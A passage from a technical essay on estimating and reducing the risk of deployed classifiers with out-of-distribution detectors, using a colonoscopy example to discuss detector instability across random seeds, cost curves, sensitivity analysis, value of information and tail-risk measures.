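Tuning the threshold as advised also makes the estimator more sensitive to errors in s. The best threshold under the normal model gives t = 0.97 and s = 0.28, which lowers t + s − 1 from 0.50 to 0.25 and doubles the effect of a small error in s on the estimate. A hospital can avoid this problem by storing the detector's raw scores, then using the low threshold to decide which images go to a clinician and counting the scores above the midpoint threshold to estimate p.

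Some harmful changes do not affect the flags. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes an experiment on networks that make predictions from tables of data, in which the relation between the inputs and the right answers changed but the inputs did not. On nine of ten datasets, the detector's area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, while the network's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. No monitor could have detected this without access to some right answers. The same would happen if a hospital adopted a new definition of which growths count as polyps, because the images, the flags and the estimate of p would all stay the same.

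### Detector scores that do not repeat

The Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that t and s are constant. A team makes the same assumption when it calculates a slope once and uses it to plan a year's work. But t and s can both change with seemingly minor details of training.

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a network ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights. Accuracy was about 93 percent every time, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They then measured how well a nearest-neighbour detector, the type that did best on polyps, recognized photographs of house numbers as shifted. Its area under the ROC curve had a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best and worst runs were 50 points apart.

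In the normal model, one standard deviation above or below the average corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.84 or 0.59. At the colonoscopy starting point, that difference would be worth about $420 per patient, far more than most of the improvements discussed so far. A team that retrained its network and saw the detector improve could easily credit its own work when the improvement came only from the random seed.

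Szyc and colleagues' explanation is that many internal representations separate the categories equally well. A nearest-neighbour detector also depends on where the familiar examples lie within the representation. The researchers had 5,000 training images per category, spread over a space of about 2,000 dimensions.

Detectors that use the network's outputs varied less between runs on these photographs. The best and worst runs of one that uses only the network's confidence were 3 points apart. But on news articles, the same detector varied by 36 points and the nearest-neighbour detector by only 15, so neither type is stable everywhere. Choosing a different random sample of 10,000 shifted images changed the results by only about one point, so, as with a_out, a larger test set of the same kind would do little to reduce the main source of error.

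Newer studies have found similar instability when the underlying network changes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examines detectors built on models that link images with text. Replacing only the model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings. Krumpl and colleagues found that the training method matters too. Developers usually choose a detector by its average score on benchmarks or by tuning it on a separate set of shifted data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead examines whether the geometry of the classifier's own representation can guide the choice.

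Averaging a score over several datasets can make it steadier. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests small programs that estimate a language model's uncertainty from its internal activity. For one of these, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.10 on one dataset but 0.05 for the average over three, about what one would expect if the seed affected each dataset's score independently. Such an average is useful for comparing methods, but a hospital will run one trained network on its own images, so it gets that network's t and s.

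A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, one detector appeared to recognize abnormal conditions well but was mostly distinguishing early time steps from late ones. When the paper compared normal and abnormal runs at the same time steps, the detector's area under the curve was 0.539, close to guessing.

#### Different shifts, different detection rates

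Even a fixed detector has a different t for each kind of shift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats an older benchmark of statistical tests that compare a batch of inputs with the training data. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per batch, the tests detected about 60 percent of shifts that changed both the images and the mix of categories. For images altered to fool a network, two of the three tests detected nothing and the third detected 7 percent. Larger batches generally help, but in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) how much they helped varied substantially between models and methods.

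Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite another of their studies, from 2025, which found that many detectors do not generalize well from one type or severity of shift to another. They did not see this problem in their five collections, but warn that it would make the risk estimates poor.

System risk depends partly on whether the detector and the classifier do badly on the same inputs. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tests a detector for robots controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions. When the layout of the scene changed, the robot failed in 27.5 percent of trials and the detector caught 61 percent of cases. When the camera changed, the robot failed in 77.5 percent of trials, but the detector caught every case.

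Suppose these two shifts are equally common and that, within each, the flags are independent of the failures. Undetected failures then occur in 5.4 percent of shifted cases. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average failure rate gives 10.2 percent, which is too high because the detector misses only the milder shift. If the detection rates were swapped, the correct figure would be 15.1 percent. A team should therefore put each important kind of shift on its own branch of the tree, with its own t, a_out and frequency.

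### Testing a ranking

To check a ranking, the team should calculate both slopes for each possible set of inputs, subtract one from the other, and see how often the difference changes sign. Checking whether separate intervals for the slopes overlap can be misleading because the slopes share inputs. At a shift rate of one half, for example, the price of a missed polyp scales every saving but does not affect the order. If that price could be anywhere between $6,100 and $61,000, a detector point would save between about $17 and $165 and a classifier point between about $30 and $305. These intervals overlap widely, even though a classifier point saves more at any given price.

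#### Cost curves

When the shift rate is the main unknown, a cost curve may be enough. It plots a classifier's expected cost over the full range of conditions the classifier might meet, whereas a test score covers only one set of conditions. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed cost curves in the 2000s, and Petty (2025) recommends them in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*.

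A detector is itself a classifier with two categories, so the method applies to it directly. Let B again be the saving from flagging a shifted input and C the loss from flagging a familiar one. In one of the versions that Petty gives, the horizontal axis is p and the vertical axis is

y = [(1 − t)pB + (1 − s)(1 − p)C] / [pB + (1 − p)C].

The numerator is the loss from the detector's mistakes, and the denominator is what that loss would be if the detector were always wrong. The plot also has curves for flagging everything and flagging nothing, since a detector whose loss is higher than either of these is not worth using.

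For the colonoscopy detector with t = s = 0.75, y is 0.25 at every shift rate. If a_out is 0.33, this is lower than the y of both simple policies only when p is between about 0.06 and 0.36. Below that range, the hospital should accept every answer, and above it, the hospital should flag every image for a clinician to examine, which gives a y of about 0.16 at p = 0.5.

The same kind of plot, with R against the shift rate p, can compare development projects. R is linear in p, so each improved system is a straight line, and two values of p are enough to draw it. The lines for a better detector and a better classifier cross where the ranking changes, which is at p = 0.75 in the first comparison above.

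#### Varying all the inputs at once

With several unknowns, changing one at a time can hide how they combine. An error in a_out matters more when p is high, for instance. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. If Y is the result and X one of the inputs, the first-order Sobol index of X is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if the analysts learned X. Any variance that the first-order indices do not account for comes from interactions between inputs.

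Let Y be the detector's saving minus the classifier's, both per point. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a_out is equally likely to be 0.33, 0.71 or 0.74. The index is then 0.73 for p and 0.21 for a_out, and the interaction between them accounts for the rest. The classifier saves more in 92 percent of cases, and the detector saves more only when a_out is 0.33 and p is above 0.75.

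### Which unknown to measure

These indices suggest that the hospital should measure the shift rate first, but that might waste money. A measurement helps the team choose a component only if some possible result would change their choice. The value of information is the expected saving from choosing after the measurement minus the expected saving from choosing now.

Under the assumptions just used, the team would choose the classifier if it had to decide now. It would still choose the classifier after learning only p, because the classifier saves more at every shift rate on average over the three values of a_out. It would also choose the classifier after learning only a_out. Measuring just one of the two therefore would not change the decision, even though p accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance.

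Learning both numbers exactly is worth something, because the team would switch to the detector in the 8 percent of cases where that is better. The average gain is about $0.54 per patient for each point of improvement, or $5.40 per patient if the choice is between two ten-point projects of equal cost. At $5.40 per patient, a hospital with 10,000 patients a year should pay at most about $54,000 per year of benefit to learn both numbers.

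The value of a measurement depends on which decision it informs. Suppose the hospital knows that p is 0.5 and must decide whether to use the system at all or have a clinician examine everything for $1,925. R would be about $2,090, $1,807 or $1,785, depending on a_out. The average is $1,894, so the hospital would use the system. If it measured a_out first, it could choose the clinician in the one case where the system costs more. This would save about $55 per patient on average, or $550,000 a year. The same measurement has no value for deciding which component to improve, because at p = 0.5 the classifier is the better choice for all three values of a_out.

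The accuracy most worth improving may therefore not be the one most worth measuring. At the starting point, system risk is most sensitive to accuracy on familiar images, but the usual held-out test already measures that well. Risk is much less sensitive to accuracy on shifted images, but that accuracy is far less certain, and testing on a few hundred labelled images from the hospital's own equipment could show whether the system is worth installing.

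### Averages and rare disasters

A team may object to minimizing average loss even when it knows every input exactly. *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers* (Salako, 2020) shows how different two classifiers with the same average loss can be. With the river study's losses of 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, a classifier that makes only false alarms and is wrong half of the time has an expected loss of 1.5 per input. So does one that makes only misses and is wrong 1.5 percent of the time. The second is far more reliable, but each of its failures does much more damage, and the standard deviation of its loss is about 12, compared with 1.5 for the first.

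Salako proves the general result that, among classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable have the largest losses when they fail. He therefore recommends considering both the average and the variance of the loss, as investors do when they choose a portfolio. A team can also choose at random which classifier handles each input, as a compromise between frequent small losses and rare large ones.

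For uses where no failure is acceptable, Salako suggests estimating the probability that a classifier gets the next n inputs right, using a method that gives a cautious estimate from very little prior knowledge. Suppose engineers think, before testing, that a classifier has a 50 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and it then passes them all. The most pessimistic estimate consistent with this is a failure probability of 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.0007 per input. The probability of 1,000 more successes is then at least 50 percent, a guarantee that would be too weak for many regulators.

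In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) objects to averaging over shifted inputs, because a single incident can destroy trust in a model. He proposes the expected maximum risk, which is the worst loss one should expect among a limited number of inputs. It depends on how many inputs the system handles and how often shifted ones occur. He also argues that once a system is robust enough to shifted inputs, detection becomes redundant and effort should return to familiar inputs. He found that errors on familiar inputs often account for most of the total risk on popular image benchmarks.

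A model much simpler than a full analysis shows both the appeal of this measure and a weakness. Suppose that one input in 10,000 causes a disaster of fixed size, that nothing else causes any loss, and that a better detector would halve the rate of disasters. The expected maximum is then proportional to the chance of at least one disaster.

| Inputs handled | Chance of a disaster now | Chance with the better detector | Disasters prevented on average |
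|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 5 |

With 100 inputs, a disaster is already unlikely and the team can reasonably work on something else. With 100,000 inputs, the better detector prevents five disasters but hardly changes the expected maximum, whereas expected cost includes all five. A measure of the worst single event is about the same for ten disasters as for one, so it can undervalue safety work in the systems that handle the most inputs.

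For a single colonoscopy patient, leaving aside the $50 credit, the cost is $6,735 with a missed polyp and $635 without one. Any risk measure that rises with the probability of a miss therefore ranks the components in the same order as expected cost. Some measures, such as conditional value at risk, do not respond to small changes in that probability here. Conditional value at risk, which is common in finance, is the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases. At the starting point, about 24 percent of patients have a missed polyp, so the average over the worst 5 percent is $6,735 and stays there after any small improvement.

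The ranking can change if shifts come in clusters and the hospital cares about its worst month. A shift rate of 0.5 might mean that half of each day's images are shifted, or that a faulty camera affects every image for half of the year. R is the same in both cases, but in the second the cost per patient is about $2,620 in a bad month and $1,560 in a good one. If a_out is 0.33, raising both detector rates by one point saves $28.0 per patient in a bad month, compared with $14.9 for the classifier. A hospital that wanted to limit its worst months would improve the detector, even though the classifier gives the larger saving over the year.

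The usual defence of expected cost is that the total cost of many independent inputs stays close to the number of inputs times R, so a low average means a low total. That argument is weak when one fault affects thousands of inputs at once. A better defence is that prices can reflect how much worse a disaster is than many small losses. Suppose a regulator caps the probability P of some disaster. Under standard conditions, the best system within the cap also minimizes R + λP for some number λ, and the slope in an accuracy a becomes

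∂R/∂a + λ ∂P/∂a.

This is the ordinary slope with λ added to the loss assigned to the disaster. The team can keep the event tree and all the methods for computing slopes, as long as P is also a probability the tree can express.

The argument fails if one disaster would end the project. A company that would close after its first fatal accident cannot offset that accident against savings on later inputs, because it will never handle them. It should first work out how many inputs it must handle to survive and how likely a disaster is within that number. Then it should compare slopes only among the options that keep this probability acceptably low.
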